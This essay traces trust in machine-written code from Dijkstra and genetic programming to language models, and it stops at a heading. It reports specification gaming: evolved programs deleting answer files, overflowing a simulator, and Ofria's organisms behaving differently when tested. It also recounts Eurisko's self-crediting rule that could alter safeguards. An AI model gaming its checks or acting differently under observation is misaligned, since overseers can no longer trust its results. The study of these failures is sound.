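# Readable machine-written code and the safety of automated programming, from evolved programs to language models

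## What it takes to trust a program that a machine wrote

Automated programming, also called program synthesis, is the production of computer programs by machine. The machine may start from a precise statement of what the program must do, from examples, or from a description in ordinary language. For several decades much of the field relied on search, in which a computer tried many candidate programs and kept whichever scored best. Genetic programming, the best-known search method, makes new programs by randomly changing high-scoring ones and mixing their parts. Programs found by search often looked like nothing a person would write, and critics counted this against them. Since 2021, language models have largely taken over the work. These neural networks learn from huge collections of human text and code, so they write programs with sensible names, tidy layout and comments.

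The newer programs are much easier to read, but it is less clear that they deserve more trust. People who can follow a program may check it, or they may feel reassured and move on without checking. Oversight depends a good deal on which they do, because it requires people (or tools they trust) to check what a machine has produced and be able to reject it.

### Source code, test suites and specifications

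Source code is the text of a program in a programming language such as Python or C. Other software, often a compiler, translates it into instructions for a processor. A test suite is a set of inputs with expected outputs, which somebody compares with the program's actual outputs. A specification states what the program must do and is separate from the program. For example, "The output contains the same items as the input, in increasing order" specifies sorting for every possible list, including those that nobody thought to put in a test suite.

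Tests are therefore a weak kind of specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) puts them at the end of a scale where specifications are easy to write but partial, with full logical descriptions at the other end. A program that passes its tests is plausible, but it is correct only if it does what its user intended on every input. Lahiri objects that language models produce code in a way that makes it plausible but does nothing comparable to make it correct.

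### Reading, testing, proving and trusting the maker

People can trust a program because someone has read it, tested it, or proved something about it, or because they have reason to trust its maker.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) made the classic argument that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Testing only a sample leaves whole classes of awkward cases untried. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of the multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed every one to be right.

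Dijkstra's answer was to read the program closely. He argued that nobody can convincingly demonstrate the correctness of a mechanism treated as a black box, so the checker has to look inside and reason from its structure. The writer must therefore give the program a structure that people can reason about, and this matters more as the program grows. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly p^N, so a hundred components that are each 99% likely to be correct make a program with about a 37% chance of being correct.

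A proof about a program covers every possible input. Writing one used to take too much work for almost everyone. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, recalls that seL4, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009 and needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Language models now do some of this work. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how a general-purpose model translated the compression library zlib into Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. The model then proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original for any input under a gigabyte. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), people reviewed the specifications but not the generated code or the proofs.

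Such a proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be poor. The zlib theorem is a real achievement, yet it would also hold for a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged. Ruling that out takes other evidence, such as the library's existing test suite, which the Lean version also passed. A proof also doesn't cover whatever the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts how fuzzing, or feeding a program many unusual inputs, turned up a memory error in the Lean supporting software that a verified zlib relied on.

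De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described the difficulty with specifications in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that what people want from a program is informal while the program is formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step that no proof covers. A programmer whose verifier prints "VERIFIED" knows that the program matches its specification, but not yet that it is safe. They also thought that proofs nobody could bear to read were worthless, which is less convincing now that machines routinely check proofs, but their point about the informal step has held up. *claimcheck* (2026) describes a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list meets it. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) has a maximum-finding method that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still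 satisfies its specification, which accepts any non-negative number.

Careful readers don't always catch such errors. Lahiri reports that expert reviewers had labelled as "strong" a specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. An automated check found that an empty result satisfied it whatever the lists contained. As Lahiri notes, only the user has the final say on whether a specification is right, and the user's intention isn't recorded in any file.

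The remaining basis for trust is the program's maker. Most people who run software have read none of its code and rely on whoever produced it, and even diligent readers do so more than they may realise. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a doctored compiler could plant a secret password in a login program and reinsert its own doctoring whenever someone recompiled the compiler, while the source code of both programs stayed clean. Reading the source would not reveal the attack, so Thompson fell back on trusting the people who wrote the software.

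It is hard to place that kind of trust in a machine. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI coding agents write security software, but treated the agent as unreliable and accepted its work only after it had passed independent checks. Readers may not even know that a machine wrote the code, since machine-generated code has no consistent visual signature (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

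### A leap-year function that passes its tests

An invented example shows how a program can meet one of these grounds for trust and fail another. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* page, years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years that are not divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not. Suppose a programmer wants a function that applies this rule and will accept any candidate that passes four tests by returning true for 2000 and 2024 and false for 2019 and 2023.

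Here is a candidate in the style of an evolved program. The percent sign gives the remainder after division.

```
def f(a):
    return (a + 4 * (a - 7)) % 4 < (a * 3 - (a + a)) - (a - 1)
```

A patient reader can untangle it. Everything to the right of the "less than" sign simplifies to 1 for any year. On the left, the expression inside the first brackets equals 5a − 28, which has the same remainder as the year when divided by 4. The function returns true when that remainder is less than 1, so it tests only whether the year is divisible by 4.

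Here is a candidate in the style of a language model:

```
def is_leap_year(year):
    # Gregorian rule: every fourth year is a leap year,
    # except century years not divisible by 400.
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The two functions compute the same thing. Both pass all four tests, and both wrongly return true for 1900. The test on 2000 misses the error, even though 2000 is a century year, because divisibility by 4 gives the right answer for that year. More tests of the same sort would help slowly. Each 400-year cycle has 100 years divisible by 4 but only 97 leap years, so a test on a random year exposes the error with probability 3 in 400, and it takes 93 such tests to have a better than even chance of finding it. Tests on years between 1901 and 2099 would never find it.

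A reader who knows the leap-year rule and looks at the last line of `is_leap_year` will see the mistake at once, because the comment mentions 400 and the code does not. A hurried reader may approve the function because it has a good name and a comment that states the rule correctly. The function `f` is unlikely to reassure anyone, but few people would spot its error by eye.

A similar error occurred in practice in Philipp's project. An agent wrote an encoding routine for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and fixed the number of bits per coefficient at two, which is correct only for the scheme's smallest parameter set. The routine passed every proof, but the proofs ruled out only crashes and similar faults. It also passed the official tests for the smallest set, and only the official tests for the larger sets exposed the defect. Philipp also warns about tests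 that the agent writes itself, because the code and the tests can share the same wrong assumption. A model that wrote code treating every fourth year as a leap year would also write a test that wrongly counts 1900 as one.

But people sometimes want a program to give a wrong answer. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, Excel copied this assumption from the earlier Lotus 1-2-3 so that the two programs could share a system of dates. Correcting it now would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day, so an engineer who checked Excel against the Gregorian rule alone would be using the wrong specification.

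### What "legible" can mean

People who call machine-written code legible may have any of three properties in mind, and `is_leap_year` has only part of what they hope for.

Readability is how easily a programmer can follow the text. Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, grant that it is subjective and settle on three measures: how much of the code is comments, how well the names convey meaning, and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the program. None of these depends on whether the code is correct, so Gao and colleagues treat correctness separately. The faulty `is_leap_year` does very well on all three. It has a single path, while the ordinary correct version, which Hüffner (2025) prints for comparison in *A leap year check in three instructions*, has three "if" statements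 and therefore four paths, a worse complexity score. Tests, in turn, do not measure readability. `f` passes all of them despite being hard to read, and *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) notes that working code can still be cryptic and a burden to review.

Verifiability is how reliably a checker with limited time can tell whether the program is correct. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) studied this property in solutions to school mathematics problems, and measured it by how accurately people judged the solutions under time limits. By its definition, the checker must accept correct work and reject incorrect work, including work that someone has deliberately made convincing. If a pleasant style leads people to accept more of everything, they accept more correct work but also more incorrect work.

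Readable code can still be hard to verify. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. A typical model writes one clear line that turns 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4. A user who wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once would expect 1, 3, 4, and reading the line doesn't show which result the user meant. Philipp's agent, writing part of the SSH protocol for secure connections, swapped two of the values that go into a key. The line that hashes the four values is easy to follow, but a reader has to check it against the standard to know that their order is wrong. A failed exchange with OpenSSH, an independent program, revealed the mistake.

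Hüffner's article presents the reverse case, a leap-year check that is nearly unreadable but easy to verify. The code multiplies the year by 1073750999, masks the result with 3221352463 and compares it with 126976. Hüffner chose the general form and used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical constraints, to find the three numbers. The check is correct for every year from 0 to 102499. Nobody has to understand the code to confirm this, because a computer can compare all 102,500 answers with those of the ordinary version in an instant. Such a comparison, which was not possible for Dijkstra's multiplier, requires a small range and an existing version that can be trusted.

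A faithful explanation accurately describes what a program does or why its maker wrote it that way. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish this from checkability, because an account of a model's reasoning can be accurate even if the reasoning is bad, and a solution can be easy to check even if nobody knows how the model reached it. The comment in `is_leap_year` gives the Gregorian rule correctly but misdescribes the line below it. Philipp also found some comments in the agents' code that did not match the code.

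*Abductive Vibe Coding* (2026) discusses asking a model to explain its code as a way to raise trust, since many tasks have requirements that are hard to state formally. Such an explanation justifies trust only if it is faithful. The paper proposes listing the conditions under which the code is adequate, which is more modest than claiming that the code is correct. Such a condition is easy to write for both leap-year functions, which are adequate if every year in use falls between 1901 and 2099. If its comment stated that condition instead of the Gregorian rule, `is_leap_year` would be sound for many purposes.

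### Opacity and underspecification

Two different worries about machine-made programs often appear together. The first, the opacity argument, is that such programs are unsafe because nobody can understand them. Its premise is that a program without usable structure can't be convincingly shown to be correct, which is close to what Dijkstra argued about programs written by people. The second, the underspecification argument, is that machine-made programs are unsafe because selection ensures only what somebody tested or stated. A program may meet every requirement and still do something unwanted in cases the requirements didn't cover.

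The function `f` is both opaque and underspecified. Rewriting it as `is_leap_year` makes it readable but doesn't fix its error on 1900, because the four tests were too few to catch it. Hüffner's expression is also opaque, but the solver had to match the full rule across a whole range of years, so underspecification is a minor concern within that range. Clearer code and better explanations address opacity, while underspecification calls for stronger tests or a better specification.

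Readable code matters a great deal for oversight because reading is one of the main ways people discover that their tests were too weak. A reader may know that 1900 was not a leap year even if the test suite does not include that year. If the code is readable, and that person reads to the last line, they can catch a mistake that the tests missed and that opaque code would hide.

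## Programs found by search, 1985 to 2011

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains in eight short essays why nobody would be able to trust the shield's software. It would have to tell warheads from decoys without anyone knowing in advance how either would behave, and keep working while the enemy destroyed parts of it. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work. One of the essays considers the popular suggestion of having computers write the programs.

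Parnas had heard people suggest "automatic programming" throughout his career. In the oldest paper he knew on the subject, from the 1940s, Saul Gorn used the term for a system that punched the right holes in a paper tape when the programmer wrote a short code. Later it covered translators for languages such as Fortran. Parnas called it a "euphemism" for programming in a higher-level language than programmers already had. If a specification spells out an algorithm, he argued, then writing the specification is programming. If it states only the desired result, the machine must work out how to produce that result, but the programs it writes are usually very inefficient, and people make mistakes in such specifications just as they do in programs. The problem was worse for missile defence because nobody had the information to write a trustworthy specification, and in that situation, Parnas wrote,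 "automatic programming is no help at all."

He was also wary of the rule-based AI programs of the time, whose developers added a rule whenever the existing rules missed a case. He found these programs poorly understood and hard to predict, and trusted them even less than badly structured ordinary programs. So both the opacity and underspecification arguments existed before many people had seen a program found by search.

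Another of his points applies to any program that people accept because of its test results. Engineers can describe an amplifier with continuous functions, meaning that a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so they can infer something about nearby inputs from a test at one point. They cannot rely on this with software, because a program can be right on a thousand inputs and badly wrong on the next. Most search methods of the following decades judged programs only on a sample of inputs.

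### Breeding programs against a score

*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) works through a run small enough to follow by hand. The aim is to find a formula that matches x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1, using only x, constants and the four arithmetic operations. The computer stores each formula as a tree, with an operation at every fork and x or a constant at every tip. It can therefore replace any branch with another and still have a valid formula.

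The run starts with a population of four random formulas. The computer gives each a score, or "fitness", by adding up its errors at 21 values of x, so a lower score is better here.

| Random formula | Total error |
|---|---|
| x + 1 | 7.7 |
| x² + 1 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 17.98 |
| x | 28.7 |

The next step is selection, in which the computer picks parents at random, with odds that favour programs with good scores. A common method is the tournament, which draws a few programs at random and takes the best. Mediocre programs still have some chance of producing offspring, which stops one early success from taking over the whole population.

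The computer then builds a new generation. It copies x + 1 unchanged and mutates the third formula, stored as 2 + 0, by replacing the 2 with a new random branch, x/x. The new formula always equals 1 (these systems define division by zero as 1 so that programs don't crash), and the error falls from 17.98 to 11.0. Crossover makes the other two offspring. For one of them, the computer replaces an x in the second formula, stored as 1 + x·x, with the branch x + 1 from the first. The offspring is 1 + (x + 1)·x, which equals x² + x + 1 and has zero error, so the run stops.

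Real runs are much larger and rarely end so neatly, but the example shows why evolved programs look odd. A programmer would normally write 1 instead of x/x + 0. The score depends only on what the formula computes, so the loop does not favor the simpler form.

Users of genetic programming still had reasons to trust the results. Poli and colleagues recommend the method for problems that nobody understands well, where a good simulator exists and an approximate answer will do. Their examples include a satellite antenna and a set of quantum algorithms, which people did not know how to design but could automatically recognise as good. Poli and colleagues also point out that every non-trivial program written by a person contains errors, and ask why evolved programs should be held to a higher standard. Their main safeguard is to keep some data hidden from the search and never use those data to choose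 which answer to present.

That is a sensible way to test a formula that estimates a temperature in a chemical plant, where the new data will resemble the old and a small error does little harm. It would not have satisfied Parnas, because the missile shield he wrote about had no realistic test data and had to work the first time it was used.

Poli and colleagues count readability as an advantage of genetic programming because it produces a visible program, often a simple equation, while many other AI techniques give the user nothing to look at. They advise practitioners to simplify the evolved formula before showing it to a customer, check that it still works, and say that they have simplified it.

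### Bloat and the penalty for length

In the early 1990s researchers noticed that evolved programs often became much longer without becoming much better. They called this bloat. The average length would stay fairly steady for some generations and then climb quickly. Long programs take more time to run, are harder to interpret and may do worse on new data.

There are several explanations for why evolved programs grow longer, but Poli and colleagues say that none is universally accepted. One is that evolved programs contain inactive code, which either never runs or has no effect on the result. If crossover replaces a piece of inactive code, the offspring keeps its parent's good score. Inactive branches tend to be smaller than the average-sized branches that replace them, so these harmless changes make programs longer. According to a later theory, crossover produces many tiny programs that are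 too short to solve anything. Selection discards them, and the programs that remain are longer than average.

Whatever the cause, the growth has to come through selection. With ordinary crossover, the offspring gain as much code as they lose on average, and Poli and McPhee showed that the expected average length in the next generation is

E[μ(t+1)] = Σ ℓ · p(ℓ, t)

where ℓ is a length and p(ℓ, t) is the probability of selecting a program of that length from generation t. If selection picked each length in proportion to how common it was, the average would stay the same. It rises only when selection picks longer programs more often than that.

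The usual remedy therefore changes the score that selection uses. If a program x has the score f(x) and the length ℓ(x), its adjusted score is

f(x) − c · ℓ(x)

where c is a constant that sets the price of each extra symbol. Suppose that one program scores 90 with 40 symbols and another scores 95 with 200. With c at 0.01 the adjusted scores are 89.6 and 93, and the longer program wins. With c at 0.1 they are 86 and 75, and the shorter one wins. With c at 3, a useless one-symbol program that scores 10 beats both of them. Poli and colleagues warn of failures at both ends, with runaway growth if c is too small and tiny, worthless programs if it is too large.

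Poli and McPhee later found a principled way to set c. They recalculate it in every generation as the covariance of length and score divided by the variance of length, which is the slope of the line that best predicts score from length. After the subtraction, the covariance of length and adjusted score is Cov(ℓ, f) − c · Var(ℓ) = 0, so longer programs no longer have an advantage on average, and the average length stays close to its initial value.

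A length penalty makes evolved code easier to read only indirectly. It removes padding, but it doesn't reward a familiar method or a sensible order of steps, and it would penalize helpful comments if the programs had any.

### Koza's two spirals

John Koza, the Stanford computer scientist who did most to establish genetic programming, thought people overvalued brevity in programs. The writer Kevin Kelly describes his work in *Out of Control* (1994). When Koza penalised length from the start of a run, he got simple programs that worked badly. He had some evidence that it was better to find a working program first and trim it afterwards, but he regarded parsimony as a mere "human esthetic". Kelly adds that the nerve circuit that makes a crayfish flip its tail to escape works even though it has loops an engineer would remove.

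Koza's best-known example of untidy code came from a standard puzzle for learning programs. Two spirals wind around each other, with about 200 points marked along them. The program is given a point's x and y coordinates and must tell which spiral the point is on. Koza started with 10,000 random formulas and left the computer running while he was on holiday, and it produced a program that classified every point correctly.

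The program is a single expression made up of 179 operations, variables and constants. It uses arithmetic, the sine function and an operation called IFLTE, which compares two values and returns one of two others depending on which is larger. One short piece reads:

```
(SIN (SIN (SIN (% (SIN X) (+ -0.12499994 -0.15999997)))))
```

This takes the sine of x, divides it by about −0.285, and then applies the sine function to the result three times. The program adds those same two constants in five places, where a programmer would have written their sum once. Elsewhere it computes y divided by y. Kelly found it incomprehensible and wrote that evolution generates code that "only an alien would write". Tom Ray, a biologist who bred self-copying programs, thought the author might be human but would have to be drunk.

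Kelly thought that almost any high school algebra student could describe the two spirals elegantly in one line. That comparison is a little unfair, because a person would probably begin with a point's distance and angle from the centre. Calculating those takes a square root and an arctangent, and Koza's program contains neither function. Some of the program's strangeness came from the small set of functions available to build it.

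Koza went back through the program's ancestors and eventually worked out how it solved the problem, so understanding it was possible but took work and required the records. Even a full understanding would have left open whether the program drew the boundary in the right place between the points used to score it. There were about 200 of these, and a program can classify them all correctly and still get the boundary between them wrong.

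### Hillis's sorters and their parasites

Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine, an early computer with 64,000 processors, and used it to evolve programs that sort numbers. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) looked for the smallest possible sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which looks at two positions and swaps the numbers there if they are out of order. The comparisons are the same whatever the numbers are, so the whole program is a list of pairs of positions. For 16 numbers, the best network anyone had designed by hand used 60 comparisons.

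According to Kelly's *Out of Control*, Hillis began with 64,000 random programs, one for each processor, and bred them for thousands of generations. The results were good but longer than the best human design. This was partly because, once most of the programs could sort most of the test lists, the lists did little to separate better programs from worse ones. The search also got stuck on programs that were nearly right, because every small change made them worse.

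Hillis then let the tests evolve too, as parasites that did well when the sorting programs failed on them. In *The two-dimensional landscape of evolution*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, he said that if a sorting program was good but imperfect, test cases that exposed its flaws became more common, and its score fell until another program overtook it. His best network had 65 comparisons with fixed tests and 61 with evolving tests, which was one more than the human record.

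In another part of the interview, Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, Hillis said that he could see every line of his sorting programs but "couldn't explain how they worked". Each line was easy to read, since it only compared two positions, but nobody could see why that particular sequence put every list in order. In Hillis's view, explaining something means turning it into a story of causes and effects, and some things may be too complicated for any such story.

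This matters less for a 16-number sorting network, because anyone can establish that it is correct without knowing how it works, as with Hüffner's leap-year check. By a mathematical result called the zero-one principle, a network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will correctly sort every list of numbers. There are 2^16, or 65,536, lists of 16 zeros and ones, and a computer can try them all in a moment.

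Hillis hoped evolution could do much more, and told Kelly that he would rather fly on a plane whose software had evolved among such adversaries than on one running software he had written himself. He reasoned that thousands of parasites would have tested the evolved software for faults throughout their existence, more thoroughly than most human testers would. This is one of the clearest early statements of the case for trusting evolved code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, later objected to evolved code on safety grounds. Flight software has no equivalent of the zero-one principle, so a program's survival shows only that the parasites found no fault among the conditions they could vary. For example, a parasite that varies only wind speed will never expose a failure that depends on a broken sensor.

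### Short programs and strange circuits

Alexia Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) searched more systematically. The user supplied a short machine-code program as the specification, and the superoptimizer tried every possible sequence of instructions, from shortest to longest, until it found one that did the same job.

Massalin's most famous result was a program that finds the sign of a number, returning 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative one. The compiler's version took nine instructions, including tests and jumps, while the superoptimizer's took four and used no tests. The shorter version relies on the carry, a single bit in which the processor records whether the last addition or subtraction overflowed.

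| Instruction | x positive | x zero | x negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double x | carry 0 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| Set the result to 0 minus the carry | result 0 | result 0 | result −1 |
| Subtract the doubled x and the carry from 0 | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| Double the result and add the carry | result 1 | result 0 | result −1 |

The program is the shortest possible for the task on that processor, given the instructions that Massalin searched, but few readers would guess its purpose. A program with no padding can therefore still be hard to read, though this one is short enough to check by hand. A full logical comparison with the original was too slow for all but the shortest candidates, so Massalin ran each candidate on test inputs, which eliminated nearly all of the wrong ones, and then read the survivors by hand before accepting them.

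In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex reported evolving a circuit that no one could have fully understood just by reading its design. It ran on a chip whose wiring a computer can rearrange, and it had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that after 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but only at the temperatures of Thompson's laboratory, and that it relied on quirks of that one chip. When Thompson switched off parts that had no connection to the main circuit, it worked less well, probably because those parts influenced the rest through subtle electromagnetic effects.

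A complete diagram of the circuit's connections would not have fully explained how it worked, because part of the mechanism depended on the physics of the chip. Thompson had scored the circuit on real hardware, so any property of that hardware that improved the score could become part of the solution. The scoring did not require the circuit to work on a different chip or at low temperatures, and it did not work under either condition.

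### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 such stories from researchers who breed programs, robots and simulated organisms. In many, the score went up but the researcher did not get what they wanted.

GenProg evolves bug fixes and scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. In one story, researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that passed by always returning an empty list, which is never out of order. The specification from *claimcheck* in the previous section has the same gap. Another experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. One program had deleted the files, and the scoring code gave every program full marks when it had no answers to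 compare the output with.

In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. Good programs were supposed to stop it quickly without putting too much force on the plane, the cable or the pilot. Almost at once he had programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. They braked so violently that they could have been dangerous outside a simulation. But the force was too large a number for the simulator to store, so it rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

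Charles Ofria's experiment is the most troubling for anyone who relies on tests. He was studying simulated organisms that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else. He then made the test inputs random, to match those of the normal environment. Some organisms then evolved to do the work that sped up their copying, but only some of the time, which gave them a chance of passing. He solved the problem by measuring speeds in the normal environment.

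Ofria's procedure removed organisms that were fast during the test, so the only otherwise fast organisms left were those that happened to be slow during it. This doesn't require an organism to have any notion of a test.

These stories aren't evidence of how often such things happen, because the editors chose the most striking of 90 submissions. But the editors think a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they selected is probably the most common surprise in the field. People found the errors by looking at high-scoring programs and seeing that they were broken, or by becoming suspicious when a hard problem turned out to be too easy. Such suspicion can be wrong. Babak Hodjat obtained a program for a signal-routing problem that seemed too short to be correct, so he tested it on every possible case, expecting to find a bug. It passed them all, and was so short because it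 relied on the order in which the system applied its rules.

### Proposing programs and looking for counterexamples

Hodjat and Hillis could check every case because their problems were small. Researchers in program synthesis wanted comparable assurance for larger problems, so they replaced the score with a specification and had the computer look for inputs that violated it. In 2006 Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues built this idea into Sketch, a system in which a programmer writes most of a program and leaves holes in the difficult places for the computer to fill. In this method, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a solver proposes a program that works on the inputs collected so far, and a verifier looks for an input on which the program violates the specification. If the verifier finds one, the system adds it to the collection and the solver tries again.

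Suppose somebody wants a program that returns the larger of two non-negative whole numbers, a and b. The specification requires the result to be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The solver can use a, b, addition and an "if" that compares two values, and it tries short programs first.

| Round | Proposed program | Counterexample | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a = 0, b = 1 | returns 0, which is less than b |
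| 2 | b | a = 1, b = 0 | returns 0, which is less than a |
| 3 | a + b | a = 1, b = 1 | returns 2, which is neither a nor b |
| 4 | if a ≤ b then b, else a | none | |

The program in round 3 is plausible in the sense of the previous section, since it gives the right answer on both inputs collected by then. If those two inputs had been a fixed test suite, the process would have ended there. Instead, the verifier turns the question "is there an input on which this program breaks the specification?" into a logical formula, and a solver searches for values that make it true. If there are none, the program is correct for every input the verifier covers, which in Sketch meant inputs up to a fixed size. The solver that proposes programs has an easier task because it only has to consider the few inputs collected so far.

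Hillis's parasites worked in much the same way, as tests that arose from the weaknesses of the current programs. But a random search produced these tests, so a program could pass them and still have faults. A verifier that covers the whole range can prove that no fault remains.

This also means that people need to be able to read the specification, because trust in synthesis rests on it. Nobody needs to understand the finished program, which may be as strange as Massalin's four instructions, provided that the verifier is sound and the specification is right. If the person who wrote the example above had forgotten the third condition, the loop would have stopped in round 3 and returned a + b, along with a valid proof that the result is never less than a or b. Reading that program would expose the mistake, but with a longer program it would be much easier to read the two short conditions and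 notice that one is missing.

Even a readable specification can be wrong, and Parnas knew from experience how hard it is to write a good one. From 1977 he led a project to rebuild the software of a Navy aircraft using precise written requirements. He found that such documents could be complete and exact, but that people often could not decide what to put in them until they had a working system to try. The project was supposed to take two to four years and was still unfinished in 1985.

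### FlashFill and specifications made of examples

Most computer users can't write a logical specification, but they can give an example. Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft Research designed FlashFill for them and published the method in 2011. Microsoft later built it into Excel. A user types the desired result for one or two rows of a spreadsheet, and FlashFill searches for a program that turns the existing text into those results, then runs it on the remaining rows.

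Many different programs can fit the same few examples. Suppose a column contains "Lovelace, Ada" and the user types "Ada" next to it. The user could want the word "Ada" in every row, characters 11 to 13, whatever follows the comma and space, or the last word. All four programs fit the example, but if the next row is "Turing, Alan", they give "Ada", "an", "Alan" and "Alan".

FlashFill therefore has to rank the programs that fit. There are often far too many to list individually, so it stores them in a compact form that shares their common parts. Gulwani's ranking follows the principle that the simplest explanation is usually the right one. It places programs higher if they have fewer separate cases and join fewer pieces together. It also places programs that copy text from the input above those that insert fixed text, and programs that find a position by what surrounds it above those that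 count characters. Under these rules, the first two candidates for "Ada" rank below the other two. Gulwani acknowledged that some of the choices were subjective but kept them because they worked well in practice.

Simplicity serves a different purpose here than in genetic programming. Koza could treat a short program as a matter of taste because his score already measured success on about 200 points. With a single example, the choice of program depends almost entirely on the ranking, which is a guess about what people usually mean and can be wrong. If a later row contains "Hopper, Grace Brewster", one of the remaining programs returns "Grace Brewster" and the other returns "Brewster", and the first example doesn't show which the user wants.

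To help users find such rows, Gulwani's system can highlight any row on which programs that fit all the examples disagree. The user needs to know what the entry for Grace Hopper should be, but doesn't need to see any code. A correction becomes another example, and FlashFill searches again. Highlighting saves a lot of reading in a spreadsheet with thousands of rows, though it can't help when all the programs under consideration make the same mistake.

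## The safety case against search-made code, 2001 to 2020

In 1983 the American AI researcher Douglas Lenat described a fault in Eurisko, a program that invented its own rules of thumb. Eurisko gave each rule a number for its "worth", and one of the first rules it invented soon had almost the highest worth possible. Lenat and his colleagues couldn't see why at first, but after monitoring the rule closely they found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko produced a promising new conjecture.

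Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, quotes Lenat's account and places it at the very beginning of the field he hoped to establish, the design of AI that reliably benefits people. Lenat's group worked out what the rule was doing, so its opacity only delayed them. The larger problem was that the rules could change the record of which rules deserved credit. Each rule's Worth score depended on that record and was supposed to reflect how much the rule contributed to discoveries. The rules could also change any safeguard Lenat added, because they had access to all of Eurisko's code. He eventually made a small part of the code inaccessible to them. Another rule was to delete all machine-made rules because they were terrible, but by luck it was among the first that Eurisko deleted.

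Yudkowsky thought Lenat's solution would probably work for any AI in its early stages, but not forever, because a system that kept improving itself would eventually have good reasons to change the protected part too.

### A chess tournament for AIs

Lenat's rules came from a program that used some knowledge of its task, whereas breeding programs by random change involves no foresight. Yudkowsky considered what such breeding would do to an AI that started out with good aims. Suppose somebody makes many copies of the AI, alters them at random, has them play chess, and breeds from the winners. This process preserves only what helps to win chess games, so a general way of thinking may give way to one that works only for chess. A concern for people's safety makes no difference to the results, so selection does nothing to preserve it. If that concern also takes up computing time, copies that lose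 it play slightly better and are more likely to be bred.

Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence bred in this way would probably not be friendly to people, but he did not know what it would be like instead. He rejected the common assumption that anything produced by evolution must want to survive and reproduce. The chess AI would learn to protect its pawns but not its own memory, because no game ever threatened its memory. Even an AI that began with a wish to reproduce, and played well for that reason, would end up with only a drive to win. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, later argued instead that AIs bred under evolutionary pressure would put reproduction ahead of supporting humans. The outcome probably depends on the setting, since the chess AIs multiply only when an organiser copies them, while Ofria's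 simulated organisms, described in the previous section, copied themselves.

An evolved AI reliably keeps a feature only if the tests used to select it check for that feature. If the AI should behave differently in different circumstances, the tests have to include those circumstances. Yudkowsky doubted that any tests could cover situations as varied as those in the real world, and concluded that blind evolution would eventually erase whatever the tests left out.

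He was less worried about breeding small components, because each has a narrow job and its own test, and the organiser can leave the part that holds the AI's goals out of the process. He thought an AI that began with a detailed and complex concern for people might be fairly robust, since almost any simple change to that concern would make the AI fail at least one test. A complicated change could still pass every test, but it would take a long time to arise, and he hoped people would have stopped using blind evolution by then.

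Yudkowsky expected AIs to stop evolving code because it wastes computing power. If an AI has 1,000 units of computation for improving itself, and testing a change takes 10, it can put 990 units of thought into one change, put 90 into each of ten, or test a hundred random ones. He thought a capable AI would nearly always do better with a few carefully chosen changes, and he found it hard to imagine a mature AI evolving anything larger than a sorting routine.

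### Evolved programs and neural networks

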